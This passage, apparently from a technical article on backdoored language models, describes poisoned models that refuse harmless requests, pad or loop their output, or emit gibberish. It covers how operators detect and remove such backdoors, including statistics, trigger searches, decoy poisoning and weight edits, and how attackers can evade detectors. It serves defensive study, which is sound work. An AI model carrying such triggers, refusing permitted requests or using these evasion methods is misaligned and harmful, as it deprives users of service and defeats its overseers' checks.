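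Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates. Somebody looking for a backdoor would face the same obstacles, and the privacy controls would especially hinder the search because the trigger is in users' prompts.

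In a later case, from April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, and two related products to three product changes rather than to the model or its servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the agent and which features they relied on. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, which showed that the model itself was sound.

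One of those changes was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Willison (2026) reports that a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. To a user who did not know about the change, an hour's break would have looked like a trigger. A fault that appears only under a particular condition can therefore be an accident.

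### What users and monitors notice

The four kinds of backdoor differ in how likely someone is to notice that anything is wrong.

| Backdoor | What the user notices | What an automatic monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Nonsense, at once | Improbable text or unexpected characters |
| Endless output | Repetition or rambling, unless it is in hidden reasoning | Answers that reach the output cap |
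| Length | A long answer, or only a delay if the reasoning is hidden | Little, because length varies and the answer ends normally |
| Targeted refusal | A refusal that may look like a rule or a limit | Little, because the response is short and fluent |

Zhipu's engineers found a way to detect the two conspicuous failures with little extra computation while the model is still writing. Their servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. The model accepts very few drafted tokens when the text is garbled and almost all of them when it repeats itself. The company's monitor stops an answer if the accepted runs are shorter than 1.4 tokens after the first 128 tokens, or if the model accepts more than 96% of the drafted tokens.

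Such a monitor should detect gibberish and simple loops whatever their cause, so it cannot identify a backdoor as the cause. The operator could easily record a triggered answer as another cache error. Retrying the request would help distinguish the two. If a random fault affects 4 in 10,000 requests, a second attempt has only a 0.04% chance of failing too, whereas a reliable trigger makes every attempt fail.

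Length backdoors and targeted refusals are less likely to produce complaints. A user who receives a faithful but overlong summary still has a usable answer, and one who receives a refusal with a plausible reason, like those AutoPoison generates, may accept it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users blamed themselves when Claude Code got worse. Complaints help operators find faults, and Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it isolate the bugs of 2025. If nobody reports the refusals, the operator has only overall statistics, in which a rare trigger is very hard to see.

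### A rare trigger in an ordinary refusal rate

In this invented example, a clean assistant falsely refuses 2% of harmless prompts. Someone then plants a backdoor that always causes a refusal, with a trigger that appears in one of every 2,000 prompts. The overall refusal rate becomes

(1,999 / 2,000) × 2% + (1 / 2,000) × 100% ≈ 2.05%

In a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts, the operator should expect about 205 refusals instead of 200. The number of refusals varies by chance from one sample to the next, even when nothing has changed. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is

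√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

Five extra refusals are about a third of a standard deviation. For the increase to reach two standard deviations, the operator would need about 330,000 prompts and would have to know the clean rate exactly. Even a sample of that size might not settle the cause, because a slight change in what people ask about could also move the rate from 2.00% to 2.05%.

The five prompts that contain the trigger look very different. The assistant refuses all of them, and the probability of this happening by chance in a clean model is

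0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or about one in 310 million. The same five refusals are lost in the overall rate but stand out once somebody groups the prompts by phrase.

This calculation assumes that the five refusals are independent and that the tester chose the phrase in advance, but either assumption may be false. All five prompts might come from a locksmith asking about locks, a subject on which the clean assistant might refuse half the time. The chance of five refusals would then be about 3%. Searching through many phrases also produces coincidences. If an operator examines a million phrases that each appear in two prompts, about 400 will have two refusals by chance. Among a million phrases that each appear in five prompts, the expected number with five refusals is 0.003. A search through the logs can therefore suggest phrases to test, but testing them requires new requests.

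### Repeating the request

The earlier test for refusals, which compares a suspect model with a clean one, with and without the trigger, also works for the other failures. Instead of the refusal rate, the tester measures the share of gibberish answers, the share of answers that reach the cap, or the average length. A good clean model is a relative of the suspect one, such as the model the developer built it from. Running the suspect model on other servers helps to distinguish a fault in the weights from one in the equipment.

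The table shows the pattern that each cause would usually produce.

| Cause | Suspect model without the phrase | Clean relative with the phrase | Suspect model on other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on some servers | Fails about as often | Works on sound servers | Works on sound servers |
| General tendency to loop, overthink or refuse | Fails about as often | May also fail | Still fails |
| Ordinary overreaction to a word | Works | Often fails too | Still fails |
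| Learned association specific to the suspect model | Works | Works | Still fails |

A backdoor belongs in the last row, but so does an association that the model learned by accident.

The tester needs several samples of each version because a model's answers vary. Guan and colleagues generated 16 lines of reasoning for each question, and the share of surplus tokens differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two from the same model. One long answer with the phrase and one short answer without it are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Testing for refusals takes fewer samples when the model rarely refuses without the phrase. If it refuses 2% of the time without the phrase, ten such attempts would produce three or more refusals less than once in a thousand tests.

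Repeated samples should use the live service's temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so ten runs may all give the same answer and provide no more evidence than one. Clean reasoning models also loop most at that setting.

Using several servers matters because repeated requests often return to the same one. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after a wrong server had handled a request, follow-ups in the conversation were likely to go there too. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server and each request is assigned independently, the chance that five requests all reach a faulty server is about one in 30 billion. If the first assignment determines the other four, the chance is 0.8%. A user who mentioned the Copper Lantern in an affected conversation might see five bad answers in a row and wrongly blame the name. Starting a new conversation for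 each attempt and alternating the two versions of the request reduces this risk.

Replacing the phrase is also better than deleting it, because deleting "copper lantern" makes the request shorter and more ordinary, which could itself change how long the model reasons. Substituting "silver kettle" keeps an equally odd pair of words in the same place. If only the original phrase causes the failure, unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation. A synonym is unsuitable as a replacement because a backdoor can respond to synonyms too, as the one that responded to "briefly" did.

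### What the test can miss

The test is useful only when someone already suspects a phrase. A café owner might notice that questions fail whenever they include the café's name, but most users have no reason to compare different versions of a request. Without such a clue, the defender has to search for the trigger automatically, which is much harder. The test can also mislead someone who knows only part of the trigger. If the backdoor needs one part in the instruction and another in an attached document, a tester who copies only the instruction will see the model work normally.

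Clean models can also react to particular words, which can cause a false alarm. Suppose an assistant refuses a question about killing a computer process but answers when the tester writes "stopping" instead. Ordinary safety training is enough to explain the refusal. If the clean relative had similar safety training, it should also refuse the "killing" version, which would reveal the false alarm. If it had no safety training, it will answer both versions and make the suspect model look poisoned.

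The choice of relative can cause other errors. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. At zero temperature, the smaller model looped in 30% of its answers and the larger one in 4%. The researchers attribute the gap to imperfect learning. A difference between relatives is therefore evidence of a learned association only if it depends on the phrase. Even a difference that depends on the phrase could be innocent if the phrase makes a problem harder and the smaller model is worse at hard problems.

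A related model may share the backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the original model and all the assistants made from it may react to the trigger, and comparing them will wrongly suggest an ordinary overreaction to a word. A model that another developer trained on separately collected data is less likely to share the backdoor, but it has more innocent differences from the suspect model. Comparing the suspect model with both kinds is safer.

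### From a phrase to an intention

Suppose the test succeeds, so that the suspect model refuses every request that mentions the Copper Lantern, on every server, and two unrelated clean models answer them all. This shows that the suspect model has learned to associate the phrase with refusal, but not that anyone intended it to.

Training data can create such an association by accident. A company might fine-tune its assistant on old customer-service conversations in which employees declined every question that named a former partner. A website with faulty software might publish thousands of pages on which its own name comes before garbled text. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger. The training process does not depend on why a document was published, so a single broken website could plausibly have a similar effect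 without an attacker, though nobody has demonstrated this.

The problem can be stated in terms of odds. The odds that somebody planted the association change with the test result as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if planted) / P(result if accidental)

A planted association and an equally strong accidental one would produce the same test result, so the result hardly changes the odds of one over the other. The test can rule out many other causes, but telling these two apart requires different evidence.

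As with policy refusals, that evidence is mainly in the training data and its records. Hundreds of documents that pair the same rare phrase with nonsense are suspicious if they appear on unrelated websites, and more so if they imitate a chat between a user and an assistant. They are less suspicious if they all come from one site and contain the same display error. Edit histories, account records and data suppliers' contracts may show who added the documents and when, but that person may have copied them without knowing what they contained.

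Motive is weak evidence that a fault is deliberate. A provider that charges by the token gains from long reasoning, but clean models also overthink. A competitor would gain from an assistant that refuses to discuss the Copper Lantern, but so might anyone who wanted to frame the competitor. Suspicion can also fall on a company whose problem is a bug. Willison (2025) noted in September that Anthropic was responding to accusations as well as reporting its faults, and the company stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The deployment dates and test results in the company's account support bugs as the cause, but its customers could not check them without access to the servers.

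An operator can restore the service without finding out whether the association behind the fault was planted or accidental, because replacing the model removes it either way. Anthropic made a similar choice with the compiler bug, reversing the change on Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the fault there.

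## Finding and removing the backdoor

Replacing a backdoored model works only if a clean one is available. An operator who has paid for a long fine-tuning run may prefer to find the trigger, or to remove the backdoor behaviour and keep the rest of what the model learned. The options depend on what the defender can access. A developer has the training data, anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, and a customer of a hosted service has only the model's outputs.

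### Screening the training data

Random characters are the easiest poison to detect, because any language model gives them a very low probability. A filter that scores whole documents can still miss a short stretch of them. Suppose a web page has 1,000 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 10, followed by 50 random tokens with a perplexity of 100,000. The perplexity of the whole page is

(10^1,000 × 100,000^50)^(1/1,050) ≈ 15.5

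which is unremarkable. Scoring the page in blocks of 50 tokens would expose the random part, but it would also reject many pages with product codes or encryption keys. Neither version would catch poison made of repeated sentences.

A filter that reads only text cannot detect a missing EOS token, because the training software usually adds EOS when it prepares the examples. The developer has to check whether each prepared example ends with EOS. This test is exact, but some clean examples will fail it because the software cut them off at a length limit. The test also doesn't help against a publisher who suppresses EOS through the training objective, since that attack worked even when the poisoned examples ended normally.

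A developer can find a single refusal copied 500 times by counting identical answers. AutoPoison's refusals all differ, so the developer would have to use a language model to check whether each refusal is justified. This is practical if refusals are a small part of the dataset, and the check also finds poisoned examples that have no trigger.

To find unusually long answers, the developer can compare each answer with others to the same kind of request. In the legal data that Li and colleagues poisoned, a 157-token summary stands out among short ones that average 30 tokens. When the trigger is "briefly", however, every answer to that instruction is long, so none looks unusual unless the filter accounts for the word's meaning. Poisoned reasoning is even harder to find because the request rarely says how long the reasoning should be.

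These judgements follow from how attackers build the poison. They are not measured detection rates.

### Words that go with bad answers

A developer can also look for the trigger itself. In 2024, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested a screen based on word counts. Their models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the backdoor made them answer "positive". For each word w, the screen computes

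score(w) = log [P(w | examples with the target answer) / P(w | other examples)]

The developer takes the highest-scoring words, inserts each into examples from the other group, and checks whether the model's answer changes. When 5% of the positive reviews contained the trigger, it scored 2.71 and the next-highest word scored 2.34. Inserting the trigger also changed far more answers than inserting any other candidate.

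The same calculation could compare refused requests with answered ones. In an invented dataset, "lantern" appears in 200 of 300 refused requests and in 10 of 9,700 answered ones. The first rate is about 647 times the second, so the word's score is the natural logarithm of 647, or about 6.5. "Password" appears in 10% of refused requests and 1% of answered ones, so its score is 2.3. The second step needs a clean model as a control, because adding an alarming word to a harmless request can make a clean model refuse too.

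The favourable result came from poison that left the answers correct, so the attacker needed many examples. Denial-of-service poison replaces the answers, and in Raghuram and colleagues' tests, 20 examples with changed answers were enough for a backdoor that always worked. Both this type of poison and synonyms forced the developer to accept lower scores and test more candidates. A trigger subject that people mention in many different words would probably be even harder to find. When refusals are planted without a trigger, there is no trigger word for the screen to find.

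### Decoy triggers

A developer who controls training can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) do this by adding their own poison to the training data, a method they call defensive poisoning. They plant four decoy backdoors, each pairing a meaningless trigger string with a fixed sequence of random words. Each decoy replaces 1% of the training examples.

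A second round of training removes the decoys. It uses 128 clean examples, with and without the decoy triggers, and this loss:

loss = ordinary loss − 0.1 × log σ(P(normal answer) / P(planted nonsense))

Both probabilities are for a request that contains a decoy, and σ rises towards 1 as the ratio grows. The loss therefore falls as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the nonsense. Kim and Lee expect the attacker's backdoor to disappear too, because the model now represents all the triggers similarly.

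Their measurements partly support this. They recorded how each trigger shifted the model's internal state. For refusal backdoors, an average of 37% of the shift lay in directions shared by decoy and attack, compared with the 0.1% or less expected for random directions.

The attackers poisoned 20% of the training data. Across four types of trigger, the undefended Llama-2-7B refused 87% to 88% of triggered requests and Qwen3-8B refused 36% to 89%. The defence reduced these rates to between 0% and 4%. The defended Qwen3-8B answered 77% to 89% of ordinary requests properly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. These figures do not measure whether the defended model still refuses harmful requests.

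The number of decoys matters a lot. On a smaller Qwen model with a backdoor that produces insults, two or four decoys reduced attack success to under 2%. A single decoy left it at 99% for one type of trigger, and six left it between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many decoys teach the model to respond oddly to any odd input. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't use it to test which number works.

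### Searching for a phrase that lengthens answers

A defender who has only the weights can search for a phrase that triggers the failure. Li and colleagues built such a search for their length backdoor. It requires the model, a small set of documents, and a short and a long reference summary of each document.

The search gives each candidate phrase z a score for how much it lengthens the answer:

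ΔL(z) = average of (summary length with z − length of the short reference)

On its own, this score favours words such as "expanded" and "exhaustive", which lengthen a clean model's summaries too. An attacker would avoid them because they openly ask for length. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. They record the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and measure how it changes when the instruction goes from "tersely" to "verbosely". A phrase that moves the hidden state in the same direction gets a high penalty C(z), and the final score is

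J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ × C(z)

In one poisoned model, with λ set at 500, the two words compare as follows:

"Expanded": 240.2 − 500 × 0.124 ≈ 178

"seriously": 221.2 − 500 × 0.073 ≈ 185

The penalty moved "Expanded" from first place to 100th and "seriously", part of the real trigger, from 150th to seventh. The search starts with single tokens and keeps the ten best, which now include "seriously". It then tries adding every token to each of the ten, in every order, and again keeps the ten best. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 10%.

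The model counts as poisoned if the best phrase lengthens answers by more than a threshold. To set the threshold and λ, the defender makes five clean and five deliberately poisoned copies of the suspect model and runs the search on them. This requires no models already known to be clean or poisoned.

Across four models, two datasets and three triggers, the search detected 8 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 0 to 3 of every 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 clean models, so its ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones comes mostly from the penalty.

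The search usually found the trigger as well. For the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", it recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens across ten models. For "briefly", it recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens, but none without the penalty.

Raghuram and colleagues had doubted that a search could find a trigger phrase by building it one token at a time. In one of their models, "tell me seriously" succeeded on 99% of reviews but "seriously" alone on only 21%, so a partial trigger might not score well enough for the search to keep it. Li and colleagues' search succeeded with the same phrase, perhaps because one word of it alone lengthened summaries considerably. A trigger that has no effect until all its parts are present would be a harder test.

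The defender removes the backdoor by inserting the recovered phrase into clean examples, leaving the correct summaries unchanged, and retraining the model on them for a short time. Li and colleagues used 150 short and 150 long examples. After retraining, summaries produced with the true trigger were 100% to 114% as long as terse ones, compared with 164% to 727% before. The main removal results cover the two neutral triggers but not "briefly", the trigger honest users are most likely to type.

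### Compute and false alarms

The cost depends on how long it takes to score every English token once. For Qwen3-8B, with about 41,000 such tokens, that took 12 to 17 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With ten phrases kept at each step, finding a three-token trigger costs

1 + 10 × (2 + 3) = 51 scans

The ten test copies have a two-token trigger, which costs 21 scans each, or 210 in total. The whole procedure therefore takes 261 scans:

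261 × 12 minutes ≈ 52 hours

261 × 17 minutes ≈ 74 hours

Ten processors would reduce this to between five and seven and a half hours. Four fifths of the work goes into setting the threshold. A defender with many fine-tuned versions of the same model might be able to set the threshold once and reuse it, if it suits them all.

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle to wide use. In total, the search flagged 13 of 80 clean models, or about 16%. Suppose that one model in a hundred on a download site has a length backdoor and that the search detects 95% of them. Among 10,000 models, it would produce

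100 × 95% = 95 correct alarms

9,900 × 16.25% ≈ 1,609 false alarms

Only about one flagged model in 18 would be poisoned. Without the penalty, the share would be about one in 83, hardly better than choosing at random. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1%. Even a test on 80 clean models with no false alarms would not establish a rate that low, because a detector with a 1% rate would get the same result 45% of the time.

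Each alarm comes with a phrase, which the defender can check by comparing paired prompts on the suspect model and a clean relative. The ten highest-scoring words in the example above included "Csv" and "table", which the attacker had not planted. Some unfamiliar instruction words also lengthened clean models' summaries, which could explain some of the false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the defender only retrains the model lightly on the phrase, but it is expensive if the defender discards the model.

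### Reading the trigger from the weights

Li and colleagues' search requires running the suspect model on about two million candidate phrases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

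Subtracting the base weights from the suspect's shows what fine-tuning changed. If training taught the model to react to "lantern", the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this token unusually strongly. For every token, Khilar multiplies the change ΔW by the token's usual internal representation x, taken from the base model, and measures the size of the result:

s = ‖ΔW × x‖

The raw scores are almost useless because every fine-tuning run amplifies mostly the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. For each token, Khilar therefore subtracts the average score across comparisons of clean versions and divides by the standard deviation. The method returns the token with the highest adjusted score at any of the scanned places in the first nine layers.

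In all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the trigger. The models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both well under a billion parameters, and Khilar finalized the method before creating the triggers for the larger set of tests. The backdoors made the models agree with a user's wrong suggestion. The method measures what the model reacts to, not what it then does, so it might also work for backdoors that cause gibberish or refusals, but Khilar tested neither.

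The method can also fail against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar added the method's score for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both triggers at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack placed the backdoor above the scanned layers and filled the layers below with random changes of normal size. This defeated the method in all eight models without weakening the backdoor.

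This method finds the trigger but does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor works without the weight changes that reveal the trigger. A version of the method for detecting whether a model is poisoned raised no false alarms on six clean models. Six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, since a detector with a 39% rate would pass the same test about one time in 20.

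### Internal features that backdoors share

A defender may not need the trigger if different backdoors use the same parts of a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

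The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B and listed the ten features that differed most. They did this for three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, demand a password, or return a fixed phrase. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, and the researchers then tested those five on other backdoors, including one that makes the model refuse harmless requests.

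Suppressing one feature eliminated the planted refusals. Suppressing each of the other four lowered the refusal rate by between 0 and 68 percentage points. Amplifying the first feature produced refusals on only 39% of prompts without the trigger, so the feature seems to be necessary for this backdoor but not sufficient. The attack success rate does not measure whether suppressing the feature would also stop legitimate refusals.

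Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on one backdoor and used it to detect triggered prompts for others. On six models, its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At 0.81 it ranks about one pair in five wrongly, which is too unreliable for blocking requests when triggers are rare.

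The third use of the shared directions was to prevent backdoors from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues removed these directions from the model's internal state during fine-tuning on poisoned data, so that training could not easily build a backdoor on them. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and the success rate of one that returned a fixed phrase from 100% to 0%. Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. The researchers think this is because such backdoors overlap with the model's normal safety and instruction-following mechanisms.

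### Cutting a known backdoor out

Kim and colleagues measured that overlap and tried to work around it. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to already know the trigger. It compares the model's average internal state with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction b. It also compares refused and answered harmful requests to find four directions that carry legitimate refusals. It then edits the weights in the middle and later layers so that they no longer write along b, while leaving the refusal directions unchanged.

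If R contains the refusal directions, u is the part of b that lies outside them. The main edit to a weight matrix W is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

A case with two dimensions shows what this does. Let the first coordinate stand for legitimate refusal and the second for everything else. The backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer would normally write (3, 1). The edit changes this to (3, −2.25). The refusal coordinate is still 3, and the backdoor component is now zero:

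0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2.25) = 0

The second coordinate had to move by 3.25. If the backdoor direction were (0.86, 0.51), which is closer to refusal, that coordinate would have to move by about 6.1. The more a backdoor overlaps with refusal, the more the edit disturbs the rest of the model.

The table compares the overlap with what remained of each backdoor. An overlap of 1 would mean that the backdoor direction lies entirely within the refusal directions. The table gives ranges because each behaviour had two triggers.

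| Planted behaviour | Overlap in Gemma-3-4B | Success after NEEDLE | Overlap in Qwen3-4B | Success after NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret key in program code | 0.19 | 0% | 0.17 | 0% |
| A fixed insult | 0.40 | 0.5–3% | 0.59 | 1–2% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.62 | 0–6.5% | 0.86 | 11.5–15.5% |

Before the edit, the average success rate was 99% or higher in both models. The edit lowered scores on general ability tests by less than 1% on average, compared with 14.8% for the strongest competing method on Gemma.

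### Why refusals are harder to remove

The most direct evidence that planted refusals and safety refusals rely on some of the same mechanisms comes from another method Kim and colleagues tested, which fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary requests that contain the known trigger, each with a normal answer. This reduced planted refusals to 0.5% in all four cases, lower than NEEDLE did in three of them. But the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Training the model not to refuse when the trigger was present had also weakened its safety refusals.

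Besides overlap, a less accurate estimate of the direction b may help explain why some of the planted refusals survived. For refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues had to estimate b differently, by measuring the model's state over the same ordinary answer with and without the trigger. The resulting signal was at least a hundred times weaker than for the insult backdoor.

Defensive poisoning nearly eliminated refusal backdoors, and so did suppressing a single shared feature. The difficulty is removing the planted refusals while keeping the legitimate ones, and a study that reports only attack success does not show whether the legitimate ones survived. Losing some of them could be worse than the backdoor in a general assistant, though it may be acceptable in one that answers questions about eggs.

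### Clean fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to train the model further on clean examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. Published results range from almost complete removal to no removal.

| Study and backdoor | Clean training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues: positive verdicts, tested on the kind of review used for poisoning | 20,000–100,000 examples | 99% | 53–86% |
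| The same models, tested on other reviews | 20,000–100,000 examples | 73–85% | 5–22% |
| Kim and Lee: refusals, Llama-2-7B | 128 examples | 87–88% | 51–88% |
| Kim and Lee: refusals, Qwen3-8B | 128 examples | 36–89% | 1–87% |
| Kim and colleagues: average of six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B | 100 examples | 99.5% | 69% |
| Kim and colleagues: average of six backdoors in Qwen3-4B | 100 examples | 99% | 65% |
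| Khilar: agreement with wrong suggestions, GPT-2-medium | Early layers only, one to eight passes | 99% | 98–100% |

Khilar's result does not test this defence, although it looks like the clearest failure. The backdoor was in the later layers, and the retraining changed only the early ones, as an attacker might do to disguise them. The result shows that clean training has no effect on a backdoor in layers it does not change.

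The amount of training explains part of the remaining difference. Raghuram and colleagues used at least 150 times as many examples as the two 2026 studies, on a model with only 80 million parameters. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 100,000 lowered attack success on the original kind of review from 86% to 53%. An unpoisoned model scored 10% on that test, so much of the backdoor remained. The researchers suggest the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in those reviews, which the clean data did not contain.

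The type of trigger also matters. In Kim and Lee's experiments, 128 examples had the greatest effect when the trigger was a writing style, produced by having GPT-4o reword the request. With this trigger, refusals fell from 87% to 51% in Llama-2-7B and from 36% to 1% in Qwen3-8B. Many clean instructions probably resemble that style, so ordinary training partly counteracts the backdoor. Clean data seldom contains a rare string or an odd fixed sentence, so training on it rarely teaches the model how to respond to one.

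Kim and colleagues' figure of 69% is an average over six backdoors, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. This spread suggests that clean training removed some of the backdoors almost completely and hardly affected others.

A hundred or so clean examples are therefore not a dependable way to remove a backdoor, and a much larger number may only weaken it. The best evidence for gibberish backdoors is that those Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in pretraining survived ordinary instruction and preference training. Examples aimed at the backdoor work better, such as Souly and colleagues' corrective examples, which nearly reversed the planted behaviour. Retraining on a known trigger also targets the backdoor, but the examples have to use the right kind of request. After retraining on Kim and colleagues' 100 everyday examples with the trigger, the backdoor in program code still worked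 at least 84% of the time.

### With only the answers

A customer who cannot inspect the model can still filter its input. ONION, an older defence that Kim and Lee tested, deletes any word whose removal makes the request much more probable according to GPT-2. It cut refusals in Llama-2-7B from 88% to 45% when the trigger was a rare string. It did little against a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure, which need not contain any odd word. Refusals increased in three of the four tests on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the deletions damaged ordinary requests.

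The first part of Li and colleagues' search would also work without the weights, because it only counts the tokens in each answer. A single scan of Qwen3's English vocabulary, with one 200-token answer per candidate, would produce 8.2 million tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, 51 scans would cost about $8,400, before the cost of the prompts. However, the penalty requires the model's hidden states, and without the penalty the search flagged 66 of 80 clean models. A customer who suspects a particular phrase would do better to compare paired prompts. A customer with no particular suspicion can cap the output length, which limits the cost of endless output but doesn't reveal its cause.

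### Defences against each failure

The table gives results for each of the four failures. For refusals, the percentages are the attack success rates that remained. A dash marks a combination not tested in these papers.

Both entries in the length column come from Li and colleagues' experiments, and the endless-output column contains only dashes. Two rows also contain only dashes because those methods were tested on sentiment judgements and on agreement with users. Li and colleagues' search could probably be adapted to endless output by looking for phrases that make answers run to the cap. Few clean models should do that on an ordinary request, so the search might raise fewer false alarms. For gibberish, the search could score each answer by its perplexity.

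| Defence | Gibberish | Endless output | Length | Targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency screening | – | – | – | – |
| Defensive poisoning | – | – | – | 0–4% |
| Phrase search and retraining | – | – | 80–100% of models detected; answers cut to 100–114% of terse length | – |
| Reading the trigger from the weights | – | – | – | – |
| Suppressing shared features | – | – | – | 0% with the best single feature; less effective during training |
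| NEEDLE, with a known trigger | – | – | – | 0–15.5% |
| Normal answers to a known trigger | – | – | See phrase search | 0.5%, with more harmful answers |
| Clean fine-tuning | Backdoor survived in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments | – | – | 1–88% |
| Deleting odd words from requests | – | – | – | 45–94% |
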